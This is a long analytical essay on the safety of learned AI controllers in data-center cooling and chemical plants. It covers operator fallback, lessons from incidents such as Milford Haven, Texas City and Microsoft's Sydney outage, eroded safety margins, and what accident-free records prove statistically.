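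A data center warms at a steadier rate. In the earlier example of a 1 MW hall with 50 cubic meters of stored water, the water takes about 35 minutes to warm by 10 °C. An alarm at 3 °C above normal would leave about 25 minutes before the water reached 10 °C above normal, or about five minutes in a 5 MW hall with the same storage.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, writes that operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching the automation doesn't have that feel, so if they must act quickly, they act on very little information. They may be able to develop it in 25 minutes, but not in two and a half.

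Bainbridge therefore recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She would leave a shutdown to the operator only if the process can safely wait several minutes. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the plant. Perrow reached a similar conclusion about nuclear power.

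### Noticing and understanding

Even when operators have plenty of time to respond, they must first notice the problem. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display where little happens. Operators therefore depend on alarms, and she asks who would notice if the alarm system stopped working.

Bainbridge also thinks a person cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because engineers install the computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, and even a good decision may look wrong, as Google's operators found during the tornado watch. She suggests that the computer should use methods and work at a speed that an operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. A cooling controller that acts every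 five minutes is slow enough, but few people could follow how it chooses among 100,000 combinations of settings.

Alarms can also arrive faster than anyone can read them. At 20 seconds each, the hundred or so alarms at Three Mile Island would have taken more than half an hour to work through. Kletz describes a power failure after which a computer printed a long list of alarms. The designers had assumed the operator would immediately shut the plant down, but he watched the list print and wondered what to do. Kletz doesn't blame him, because people with too much information often do nothing.

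Something similar happened before the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. A storm had upset the whole refinery, and staff had shut down every unit but one. According to *Explosion et incendies*, a Belgian government summary by Direction risques chimiques, a low-level alarm in that unit led several valves to close. One failed to reopen, although the control room showed it as open, and several columns and vessels overfilled. The Joint Research Centre says that too many alarms overwhelmed the operators and that the layout of their screens made the cause hard to find.

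The problems began a few hours before the explosion, so the operators had far more time to respond than in the reactor example, but they did not know about the closed valve. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, also criticizes attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, in its summary *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. According to the trade magazine instrumentation.co.za, HSE's investigation concluded that plant safety should ultimately not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.

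### The tower at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, staff at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit when a distillation tower flooded with hydrocarbons, which then shot out of a vent stack. The explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* by CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. CSB had said in its preliminary findings that staff should not have started the tower, because its level indicator, its level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning.

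Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, adds that the operators had inadequate procedures and a control board that did not give them accurate information. The site still depended on them to act correctly and in time.

The accident did not involve a learned controller, but it is relevant to any fallback that hands control to a person. If a learned controller drops out because a level sensor is wrong, the operator who takes over may be reading the same sensor.

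A separate instrument can let an operator take over from an automatic controller. In *Oil & Gas Journal*'s "Averting dangers of automated controls", an engineer recalls a tower whose pressure controller and high-pressure alarm took their readings from the same point, like the column in the earlier example. He switched the steam to manual, guided by a local pressure gauge, and then connected the alarm to a different point on the tower. He could do this because the tower had a second gauge and he knew which instruments shared a connection.

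### Losing the skill

Operators who notice and understand a problem still need the skill to control the plant. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automation may become inexperienced again. Such operators may also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a plant fault or from misjudging their own last adjustment. They usually take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

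One concern in 1983 was that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running them manually, which later operators would not have. This could soon matter at Yokkaichi, where the learned controller has run the two valves since 2022. If 5% of operators are replaced each year, nearly a fifth of the staff after four years will never have routinely adjusted those valves.

Operators also have to feel entitled to intervene. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. At Yokkaichi, uneasy operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. Calling first is more orderly, but in a fast-moving accident it could use up the time available to intervene.

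A later tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, finds the issues she raised still unresolved and discusses accidents since 1983 that illustrate them. Leveson argues that operators now make mistakes mainly because they are confused about the state of the system, and predicts that AI in process control will make this worse. She also mentions an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant, where features that designers had deliberately included in the control software made the reaction harder for operators to control. Her prediction is plausible, but she extrapolates from accidents with conventional automation rather than measuring how people work with learned controllers. Operators at a plant that used to need an adjustment every 15 minutes might also now have more time to study the process.

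Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that training, an obvious remedy, can increase the problems it is supposed to reduce, as can procedures, design and automation. Bainbridge gives the example of companies that train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to use their own judgment when the instructions don't fit.

### Thirteen chillers on a roof

Microsoft's cooling failure in Sydney on August 30, 2023 shows that even a simple manual task can take too long. Lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles away, and the resulting drop in voltage shut down chillers at several data centers. Some restarted automatically, but staff had to go up to the roof and restart the other 13 one at a time, according to DCD's *Staffing levels*, which quotes Microsoft's review.

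By the time the team reached the last five chillers, the water in their circuit was so hot that it could have damaged them, and a protective mechanism correctly stopped them from starting. The cooling plant therefore had a point of no return much like the reactor's, beyond which the heat made the remedy unavailable.

Some computers shut themselves down as the two affected halls warmed. Nearly three hours after the voltage drop, staff began turning off the rest remotely. This let the water cool enough for the chillers to restart, about three and a half hours after they had stopped. Microsoft eventually restored cooling, but had to interrupt the service that the cooling was there to protect.

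Microsoft changed its explanation of the delay. In its preliminary review, it said the night team was too small for such a large site to restart the chillers in time. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that the documented emergency procedure had also failed to restart them. Microsoft temporarily raised the number of night technicians from three to seven. It later said the existing staff would have been enough if they had first restarted the chillers serving the heaviest load. It also said the original figure of three had counted only the people available to reset chillers.

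The later explanation is believable. The two halls needed at least four of their seven chillers. If each restart took ten minutes, a team that began with these halls would have four chillers running after 40 minutes, while a team that left them until last would reach the first of their five stopped chillers only after 80. The right order helps only if staff know it beforehand, and the emergency procedure had not specified it.

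Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centers in the region, preferred a third remedy, which was to fix the software. He said that the automatic restart should have worked and that people should not have to fix what software can fix. Microsoft has since changed the software, which would make this particular trip to the roof unnecessary. But the manual procedure was the fallback for an automatic restart, and staff will still need it if the new software fails.

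Microsoft's account doesn't involve a learned controller, but the incident suggests that a company should judge an override by how many machines might need it at once. If a cloud-based controller went offline at several buildings together, a small night team could face the same problem.

### Keeping the fallback in practice

Much of this is less worrying if the fallback is used regularly. Luo and colleagues' two sites switched controllers daily, so any fault in the old rules or the handover would probably have shown up within a day or two. Bainbridge similarly suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift.

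Operators could practice manual control without losing much of the energy saving. If a learned controller saves 9% of a plant's energy, running without it for one hour in each eight-hour shift would reduce that saving by about 1.1 percentage points. At Yokkaichi, an hour of manual control would mean about four adjustments to each valve per shift. That might be enough to maintain operators' skill, but nobody knows.

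Where hands-on control is impractical, Bainbridge recommends practice on a simulator. A quite primitive simulator can teach the plant's basic behavior, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she also recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies.

A planned handover at a quiet hour shows that the fallback rules can run the plant, but not that the software would detect a bad sensor and hand over during a heat wave. Kletz wanted engineers to test computers before a plant started up under abnormal conditions, including a loss of power and a loss of input or output signals. A data center could add such tests to its scheduled handovers, for example by disconnecting one temperature sensor and checking which controller takes over. On a reactor, engineers would need to run most of these tests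 with harmless contents or on a simulator.

Planned practice is also different from repeatedly having to rescue a plant. Before a batch reactor exploded in 1998, its operators had regained control of the temperature in several earlier batches, but nobody had investigated why it had risen, according to University of Michigan (2021). The tower at Texas City also had a history of startups with high liquid levels and pressures. Each recovery could have looked like proof that the operators could cope, but it was also a sign that the plants kept getting into trouble. This is a good reason to require, as Trane did, that a person turn the learned controller back on after a fallback.

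## Does a learned controller add hidden interactions or use up slack?

Override and fallback deal with a controller that has gone wrong. A learned controller could also make a plant more dangerous while working well, by adding connections that nobody knows about or using up time that staff would need in an emergency. Either change would move the plant toward the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart. A change in the controller's error rate alone affects how often trouble begins, but not the plant's position on the chart.

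### A sensor that read two degrees high

In one of the trials with Trane, the learned controller took advantage of a difference between two temperature sensors. The sensor in the shared supply pipe showed whether the chilled water was below its limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C). The sensor inside a chiller, which guided the chiller's own control loop, read 2 °F higher. A chiller set to 45 °F therefore delivered water that the supply sensor measured at 43 °F. The learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F instead, which raised the supply reading to the 45 °F limit. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the controller discovered.

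Suppose a technician notices that the chiller's sensor reads high and corrects it. The controller still sends 47 °F, but the chiller now actually delivers water at 47 °F, which is 2 °F over the limit. If old rules had held the setpoint at 45 °F, the same repair would have been harmless, because the water would only have warmed from 43 to 45 °F. Neither the controller's command nor the repair is a mistake, and they break the limit only in combination. The excess would matter little in a shopping center, but this is the kind of unplanned connection that Perrow means by interactive complexity.

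The checks before the command would probably miss the problem. The chiller's setpoint could be anywhere from 40 to 52 °F, so 47 °F was allowed. The networks that predict the water temperature were trained before the repair, so their prediction would still be close to 45 °F. Only the measurement after the command would reveal the problem. Control would then return to the old rules if the violation exceeded the tolerable amount, which Luo and colleagues don't specify.

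Daily retraining might correct the error only gradually. The system collected about 300 records a day. If the networks had already learned from three months of records, those from the first day after the repair would make up about 1% of their data, and those from the first month about a quarter. A network that could compare the two sensors' current readings might adapt faster. The engineers could also discard the older records, but only if someone told them about the repair.

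Luo and colleagues don't report such a violation, but their data show a sudden jump in chiller readings after a recalibration. They also mention other routine work that changes the plant after a model has learned it. Cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger immediately makes the chiller more efficient, and during the trials staff made several changes to the software that passes commands to the equipment.

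The example also assumes that the chiller's sensor was wrong, but a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. If the supply sensor was reading 2 °F low, the water was already at 47 °F before any repair, and every check that relied on that sensor would have passed it.

An engineer could create the same problem by adding 2 °F to a setpoint to allow for a bad sensor, but would know about the allowance and could write it down where a technician would find it. A neural network spreads the allowance over thousands of parameters. Luo and colleagues found this one by comparing the controller's decisions with those of the old rules, so it is possible to find such connections. A simple precaution would be to treat every recalibration as a change to the controller and use the old rules until someone has checked the model again.

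*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch in an occupied house in Indiana. The learned controller measured the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump, while the thermostat that carried out its commands used a sensor elsewhere. The controller kept adjusting its model of the house for a month, and its estimate of the sun's warming effect drifted below zero, as if sunshine cooled the house. The researchers attribute this partly to the sensor mismatch and partly to the lack of varied data. The heating still worked reasonably well, so a month of acceptable performance doesn't show that the controller's model is right.

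### Two degrees warmer

Optimization often saves energy by moving a plant closer to a limit. Lazic and colleagues aim to run the server floor close to its upper limits on temperature and pressure without exceeding them. The PID loops that learned controllers replace usually stay further from those limits. Zhan and colleagues write that data centers run these loops conservatively to prevent overheating. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calls the practice "over-cooling" and explains that it provides a buffer against sudden increases in the computers' load. The extra cooling wastes energy on most days, but it gives staff more time to respond if the pumps stop.

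Suppose a data hall can warm by 12 K before its computers shut down, and warms by 1 K a minute once cooling stops. Running it 2 K warmer cuts the available time from 12 minutes to 10, a loss of one-sixth. But if restarting the pumps takes nine minutes, the time staff have to spare falls by two-thirds, from three minutes to one.

An alarm at a fixed temperature wouldn't reveal the change, because the time between the alarm and the shutdown stays the same. The two minutes are lost from the period before the alarm, when an automatic restart might have solved the problem.

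Few trials measure how much of an energy saving comes from giving up margin, but Mulayim and colleagues came close in a winter trial of home heating. After they adjusted for outdoor temperature, the learned controller had used 20.9% less energy than an ordinary thermostat setting, but it had also let the average indoor temperature fall from 19.9 to 18.3 °C. When they also adjusted for the cooler house, the saving was 8.0%. A conventional MPC's saving fell less, from 18.1% to 11.3%.

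On these figures, about three-fifths of the learned controller's apparent saving came from keeping the house colder. The split is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the 20.9% is about 3% to 38%. The colder house caused some discomfort, which the occupants reported three times in the month. A data center could make the same adjustment by reporting its savings at equal air temperatures, which would separate savings due to better use of the equipment from those due to a warmer hall.

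An optimizer may also use up a margin that existed only by accident. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a controller on records from a room that students used. After the students moved out, heat lamps replaced the heat they had given off. The controller kept cooling the room even when the air was still below its upper temperature limit. After an update, the temperature stayed close to the limit. The update succeeded by the usual measure, but it also removed the margin that the earlier error had left.

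A learned controller's behavior depends on its objective as well as its limits. Ali and colleagues gave their hotel controller no reward for using less energy than its target, because it could have earned that reward by keeping a valve closed while the rooms became uncomfortable.

None of this requires machine learning. A manager who raises a setpoint by hand gives up the same two minutes. But a limit written for a cautious PID loop may have had an unwritten margin below it, and an optimizer that inherits the limit will use that margin whenever it saves energy. Engineers can protect it by writing the limit in terms of time:

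highest allowed temperature = shutdown temperature − warming rate without cooling × minutes required

If shutdown occurs at 36 °C, the hall warms by 1 K a minute and ten minutes are required before shutdown, the hall may run at up to 26 °C. At half the load it would warm half as fast, and the formula would allow 31 °C. That would be unwise where the load can double suddenly, so the formula should use the warming rate for the highest load that might arrive. The controller would still save energy by using fans and pumps better, but not by shortening the ten minutes.

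### One system, several sites

A second data center provides slack only if it is working when the first one fails. Gamble and Gao describe a single cloud-based system in multiple data centers, but they don't say whether the sites share a model. Ali and colleagues' controller uses one forecasting model for a whole group of cooling units, with a short list of numbers for each unit. A new unit starts with the group's average.

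Suppose two data centers back each other up, and each has one serious controller fault a year that lasts ten hours. If the faults are independent, both sites will have one at the same time about once in 440 years. If 5% of the faults are in shared software and affect both sites at once, both will have one at the same time about once in 20 years. On-site fallback rules should keep most of these faults from becoming cooling failures, but shared faults would still cause nearly all the cases where both sites need their fallback at the same time.

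The shared part could just as easily be a data feed or a network link as a model. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building, where failures often came from communication errors between programs rather than from the control algorithms. From their own month with the learned controller, they had only 23 usable days after excluding those with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation. A broken link is fairly easy to detect, but a feed that sends every site yesterday's weather forecast would be harder to notice because each site would still receive plausible numbers.

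Companies can reduce the risk by updating one site first and waiting a week or two before updating the others. This should catch a fault that shows up in ordinary operation. It won't catch one that appears only in extreme heat, and a heat wave may cover several sites at once. But sharing software also has a safety benefit, because engineers who find a fault at one site can correct it at all of them.

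### Unfamiliar conditions and faulty sensors

Normal operation provides few examples of emergencies. If data are recorded every five minutes, a two-hour upset produces 24 records out of about 105,000 in a year. Lazic and colleagues note that a controller in long-term use might have to explore again to learn about rare conditions and gradual changes, but they did not address that problem.

To keep calm periods from dominating its training data, the running controller learned from a new reading only if its prediction was wrong by more than twice the usual error. This sensibly favors unusual events, but a failing sensor also produces large errors. The rule could therefore train the model on faulty readings, although taking the median of several sensors would help to exclude them.

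Recent robustness tests are mostly simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tested a learned controller on simulated buildings with worse insulation than the one it had trained on. It kept them comfortable but used more energy in every case. This is good evidence that a learned controller can keep an unfamiliar building comfortable. But the extra heating uses some of the equipment's spare capacity, and if a building's insulation is damaged but its rooms stay comfortable, nobody may look for the damage. A PID loop can hide a refrigerant leak in the same way.

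Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, tests whether sensor errors worsen a controller's results. He simulated 20 rooms for 30 days, using a controller that added ventilation whenever a sensor read at least 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and compared it with an ideal controller that knew the true level. With ordinary sensor errors, the two made different choices 2.6% of the time. With drift eight times as strong, they differed 7% of the time, but air quality, comfort and energy use hardly changed.

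Part of the explanation would apply to cooling too. The air in a room changes slowly, so one wrong decision does little before the next one corrects it. But in this test, faulty sensors could not have added much to the time the rooms spent over 1,000 parts per million, which was 41% even with perfect information and 48% with no extra ventilation at all. The controller was also a simple threshold, not a learned one. Saad Saoud's simulated errors wandered up and down at random, and he warns that a constant error could do more damage. The chiller sensor in the Trane trial had a constant error.

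He also tried smoothing the readings by taking the median of the last three. This raised the disagreement with the ideal controller from 2.6% to 6.3% because it made the controller respond later. Lazic and colleagues took medians across neighboring sensors at the same moment, which doesn't cause this delay.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) covers a wider range of faults, including constant offsets, stuck sensors, missing data and sudden spikes, but it tests forecasting models, not whole control systems. A wrong forecast may have no effect if the controller would have chosen the same command anyway, or a large effect if the forecast determines whether a chiller starts. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. The missing experiment on sensor faults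 would be fairly simple. Researchers would add 2 °F to one reading on a working plant, with its old rules on standby, and observe what the learned controller does.

### What joint control removes

A learned controller can also remove existing interactions. Lazic and colleagues describe how independent PID loops on Google's server floor could become badly balanced, with some air handlers doing little while others ran at full capacity to compensate. Google had already added software to rebalance them. The learned controller chose the settings for all the air handlers together, using a model of how each one affected its surroundings. This addresses the imbalance directly and should leave fewer air handlers without spare capacity.

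The learned controller also connects machines that used to be separate. Its model predicts air pressure at one place from pressures in up to five aisles and fan speeds in up to ten air handlers. A false pressure reading that once affected the nearest control loops could now change the speed of ten fans. The model also uses the same fitted parameters for similar equipment across the floor, so an error in them would recur throughout the hall.

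Google's operators learned from the advisory system to spread the load over more equipment, which is a clearer gain. Suppose a hall needs 900 kW of cooling and has three units that can each supply 500 kW. If two run at 450 kW and one fails, the other can supply only 500 kW until the third starts. If all three run at 300 kW and one fails, the remaining two can supply the full 900 kW. Spreading the load doesn't help if a voltage dip trips all three.

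Learned controllers might also prevent upsets by keeping conditions steadier, but the results are mixed. In the heat-lamp experiment, the learned controller cut the average daily temperature violation from 1.04 to 0.07 degree-hours (one degree-hour is an hour spent 1 °C outside the comfort range). In the Indiana house, estimated comfort varied more under the learned controller than under the ordinary thermostat setting. On Google's server floor, the old PID loops held the temperature closer to its target than the learned controller did. Counts of alarms and equipment trips before and after deployment would be better evidence, but neither Google nor the Japanese plants appear to have published any.

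### Which way does the plant move?

| Change | Effect on Perrow's chart | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Learned allowance for a faulty sensor | More complex | A repair affects the water temperature through a path nobody planned |
| Running closer to a limit | More tightly coupled | Less time remains after a failure |
| Shared software across sites | More complex and more tightly coupled | One fault can affect a site and its substitute |
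| Joint control of air handlers | Mixed | Fewer conflicts between loops, but each sensor affects more machines |
| Load spread over more machines | More loosely coupled | Running machines can replace a failed one at once |
| Poor predictions in rare conditions | None | The controller makes more errors, but the plant's connections and time margins stay the same |
| Steadier temperatures | None, if the average stays the same | Fewer upsets begin |

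A learned controller probably moves a cooling plant only slightly toward complexity and tight coupling overall, as long as the operating envelope is narrow and the fallback rules run on site. Coupling is easier to control because engineers can calculate how many minutes of slack are lost and restore them with a lower temperature limit or a larger water tank. Complexity is harder to control because engineers can't set limits on interactions they haven't found.

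The distillation column at Yokkaichi may have moved further in one respect, because its controller saves steam by using more waste heat from equipment elsewhere in the plant. The pipes were already there, but relying on them more strengthens the kind of connection that worries Perrow. If that equipment stops, the column loses a larger share of its heat at once, and steam has to replace it quickly enough to keep the liquid level under control.

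## How much does the lack of reported accidents prove?

A plant can grow more complex and more tightly coupled for years before anything goes wrong. A few years without an accident therefore don't show that the plant is as safe with a learned controller as it was before. A lack of reported accidents shows even less if the controller could have contributed to an accident without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

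### What a search turns up

A web search and a news search found no outages blamed on AI control of cooling. The searches did not cover chemical accidents or the sources most likely to record them, such as the CSB's investigations, the European Union's eMARS register of major industrial accidents and the French database ARIA. They also left out the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. For chemical plants, "no reported accident" therefore mainly means that the operators and their suppliers have announced none.

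The closest match, OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents. It describes AI computing whose uneven power demand wears out batteries, generators and cooling units. In that case, the AI places a load on the plant but does not control it.

Operators' outage reports can rule out a learned controller as the cause only if they say what the cause was. Google Cloud reported that in the Dutch failure of July 2026, the chiller controller went offline during a voltage dip, and that staff later gave such controllers a portable backup power supply. That describes a controller that stopped working, not one that made a bad decision. An outside company ran the building, so the cooling there may not have used Google's software.

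The cause of the 2022 London cooling failure is less clear because, as the journalist Michael Behr noted, Google did not say in its report why the cooling systems failed. Amazon's updates on its Virginia failure, quoted in Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*, mention bringing more cooling online but give no cause. Nothing points to a learned controller in either case, but the accounts are too brief to rule out that one played a part.

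### Why near misses stay out of sight

If a learned controller lets a server hall get too warm and the old rules take over within ten minutes, no computer shuts down and no customer notices. Even the main industry survey of outages would probably miss it. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, rate the accuracy of public outage reports as "poor" and no longer collect reports of the smallest outages. Their most accurate source is a database of abnormal incidents at individual sites, which operators share under a nondisclosure agreement. Outsiders can't check whether it contains near misses with learned controllers.

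Judging by their figures, most outages never become public. They collected about 350 public reports of outages worldwide for 2023 to 2025. In a 2025 survey, half of 754 organizations reported an outage in the previous three years, and about 60% of those rated their worst one above "negligible". That makes about 230 outages at these organizations alone, counting only the worst at each. The two counts don't cover exactly the same periods or types of outage.

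An incident can also go unnoticed because of its label. After Microsoft's cooling failure in Sydney, Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* complained that the company was treating the failure as mechanical, so the bodies that track cyber incidents did not address it. The article defines cyber incidents very broadly, and its count of more than 17 million incidents comes from a private database. But AI incidents could be missed in the same way if, for example, an AI controller let a hall overheat and staff recorded only a chiller fault.

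### Three divided by the time

Suppose nevertheless that the record is complete and there really have been no accidents. If accidents happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = −ln 0.05, which is very nearly 3, so

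upper bound ≈ 3 / T

The 840-hour run at Yokkaichi lasted 0.096 years, which gives an upper bound of about 31 accidents a year. At that rate, a controller would cause an accident every 12 days on average, but would still have a 5% chance of getting through the 35-day test without one.

| Record without an accident | Years of operation | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 840-hour run | 0.096 | 31 a year |
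| One year | 1 | 3 a year |
| Four years at Yokkaichi | 4 | 0.75 a year, or one in 16 months |
| The four Japanese and Saudi units together | About 12 | 0.25 a year, or one in 4 years |
| Ten cooling plants for eight years (an invented number of plants) | 80 | 0.04 a year, or one in 27 years |
| What a chemical plant might need to show | 30,000 | 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years |

The fourth row assumes that each unit has run continuously since its operator announced direct control. The target in the last row is the accident rate from the earlier protection-layer example with a learned controller and an independent safety instrumented system (SIS). A hundred plants would have to run for 300 years without an accident to show that their rate is no higher than this target. If one accident happened, they would need about 47,000 plant-years instead of 30,000 to show the same thing.

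A clean record rules out very bad controllers. One that caused an accident every month would have almost no chance of lasting four years without one. But a controller that causes an accident once in 100 years has a 96% chance of four clean years, and one that causes an accident once in 10,000 years has a 99.96% chance. The second is a hundred times safer, which matters in a chemical plant, but four clean years provide almost no evidence of which kind a plant has.

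Uptime Institute (2025) writes of AI's "positive track record in facility operations" and, too generously, compares the remaining distrust of AI with the public's slowness to trust airlines after they had become safer. Airlines make millions of flights a year and governments investigate their crashes, so their record can be good evidence that accidents are rare. Learned controllers have a far smaller public record, and there is no comparable system for investigating their failures.

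### When the rate isn't constant

The formula gives every year equal weight, although a year without demanding conditions is a weak test. If the weather that would expose a flaw in a cooling controller comes once in 20 years on average, a site has a 67% chance of running for eight years without experiencing that weather.

The London power failure of October 2026 shows how a controller flaw can remain harmless until a particular fault occurs. The generator controller treated a live but disconnected supply as usable, which mattered only when the other supply failed. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the standby controller ran identical logic, so it made the same mistake. Any earlier day with both supplies connected would have added to the accident-free record without testing how the controllers handled one disconnected supply and one failed supply.

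The controller itself may also change. Yokogawa started a new version at Yokkaichi in April 2022, so the 840 hours strictly belong to the previous version. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day. Counting all the versions together is reasonable if the changes are small, but the formula doesn't measure their size.

Combining the accident records of several plants requires the plants to be comparable, which is doubtful for two valves on a butadiene column and the core of a gas plant that handles hydrogen sulfide. Plants with the same software may also share a flaw that has not yet appeared at any of them. After the London failure, Google planned to check the controllers at other sites with similar layouts, which makes sense because those sites could share a flaw with London.

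Underreporting loosens the bound further. If only a fraction q of accidents become public, the bound is 3 / (q × T). For the 12 years in the table, the bound rises from 0.25 accidents a year to 0.5 if half become public, and to 2.5 if a tenth do. An explosion would be hard to hide, so q should be close to 1 for the worst accidents, but it could be close to zero for a batch of spoiled product.

### Five explanations for a clean record

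| Explanation | What supports it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure was short | About 12 years of operation across four chemical units | Many more plant-years, or counts of smaller upsets |
| The units were benign | Cooling plants mostly contain water and air; the Yokkaichi column has no runaway reaction | Results from more hazardous units, with similar safeguards |
| The envelope was narrow | Two valves at Yokkaichi; deliberately tight limits at Google | How often the controller reaches its limits, and what happens when engineers widen them |
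| The safeguards worked | Published designs include fallbacks, alarms and interlocks | Counts of rejected commands, fallbacks and trips, with their causes |
| Incidents went unreported | Few companies publish violations or near misses | An outside audit of complete operating logs |

Short exposure alone is enough to explain the lack of reported serious chemical accidents, though the other explanations may also be true. Even a unit that averaged one such accident every 100 years would have an 89% chance of going 12 years without one.

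The companies probably chose easy cases. Uptime Institute (2026) finds that data-center operators trust AI most in lower-risk uses, such as analyzing sensor data and predicting maintenance needs. After the 840-hour run, Yokogawa and JSR said there were still "many situations where veteran operators must step in", according to Automation World. Choosing easier cases is sensible, but success on those units may not carry over to the ones the companies avoided.

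Some suppliers also limit their software's authority. Michael Berger of Conserve IT, an Australian energy-software company, told IEEE Spectrum that his chiller optimizer refines parameters above the basic control loop and does not control equipment. Years of safe operation with such a product would be weak evidence that a controller that moves valves is safe.

In data centers, the number of sites matters more. Daniel Mewton, a lawyer who specializes in energy infrastructure, calls full data-center outages "extremely uncommon" and cooling problems "even rarer", in remarks that Futurism repeats. Suppose a plant under conventional rules has a serious cooling failure once in 50 years, and a learned controller doubles that rate. One site would still have a 73% chance of eight years without a failure, against 85% under conventional rules. With ten sites, the chances would be 4% with the learned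 controller and 20% under conventional rules, so a clean record would be some evidence against the doubled rate. Google hasn't published the number of sites, and nobody outside the company knows whether a learned controller was running in London in 2022.

Safeguards are the hardest explanation for the lack of reported accidents to test from outside, because a safeguard prevents an accident only when something has gone wrong. If the learned controller never made a dangerous error, the safety instrumented system (SIS) has not contributed to the clean record so far, though the plant would still need it.

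Counts of smaller events would help far more than extra years without an accident. Suppose the logs at Yokkaichi showed that in four years the controller had never created a situation in which the SIS or a relief valve had to act. The bound on dangerous errors would then be 0.75 a year. If the SIS and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred, as in the earlier example, the bound on accidents would be

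0.75 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000075 a year

Showing from accident records alone that the accident rate is below about 0.00007 a year would take 40,000 plant-years without an accident. Estimating the rate from safety trips takes less data, but it assumes that the safeguards are independent of the controller. If 10% of the controller's dangerous errors also disable the safety instrumented system, the upper bound rises to about 0.0008 a year, roughly eleven times as high. Plant owners would therefore have to publish tests of the safeguards along with the number of trips.

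### Would Perrow have expected an accident by now?

Perrow wouldn't have been surprised by a few years without a reported accident, because he thinks system accidents are rare even in the most dangerous corner of his chart. He would also have little reason to expect one soon in a cooling plant, which sits near the middle. On his account, good luck and a short history are enough to explain the record, so it doesn't show that a complex plant is safe.

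Perrow's theory fits almost any record, because an accident can be called normal and the absence of one can be put down to accidents being rare. His ratings of systems' complexity and coupling may not be independent evidence either. In a footnote to *Normal Accidents*, he concedes that he may have inferred these properties partly from how often a system had accidents. He writes that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity" in a scheme that grew out of studying many systems, and that testing it would require new systems and more rigorous concepts.

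*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, contains the footnote and argues that the accident rates don't match the chart anyway. Nuclear weapons and airliners are in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining is fairly low on the chart but has a long history of deadly accidents.

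The airliners are a good counterexample, but the nuclear weapons are a poor one. By the same formula as before, 60 years without an accidental detonation rule out only rates above about one every 20 years for all the weapons together, and one every 20 years would be a terrible safety record. Leveson and colleagues also cite refineries and chemical plants against Perrow, as examples of dangerous manufacturing, but Perrow had already classed chemical plants as dangerous.

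Their better objection is that the chart puts every plant in an industry at the same position, even though their designs differ. By the same reasoning, neither an accident-free record nor an accident at one plant with a learned controller would prove much about the technology in general.

### What high-reliability theory would credit

High-reliability theory began with researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They concluded that organizations can prevent system accidents through training, technical skill, and constantly watching for small problems and learning from them. The organizational theorist Karl Weick and his colleagues later listed five habits of such organizations: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to accept simple explanations,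 attention to daily operations, commitment to recovering from errors, and deference to whoever knows most about the problem.

Someone with this view would credit the staff for much of the clean record. At Yokkaichi, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations for six months before it took over. Trane required a person to turn its controller back on after a fallback. Google now has site staff practice its revised emergency procedure twice per shift, but it introduced these drills after the London power failure. Data Center Frontier writes that few organizations rehearse a days-long loss of their primary site.

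On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, much as an operator may switch off a learned controller. Leveson and colleagues point out that this works because the sailor can only abort, and aborting almost always leads to a safe state. A cooling plant with good conventional rules comes close to having such a state to return to, but a batch reactor in the middle of a reaction may not have one.

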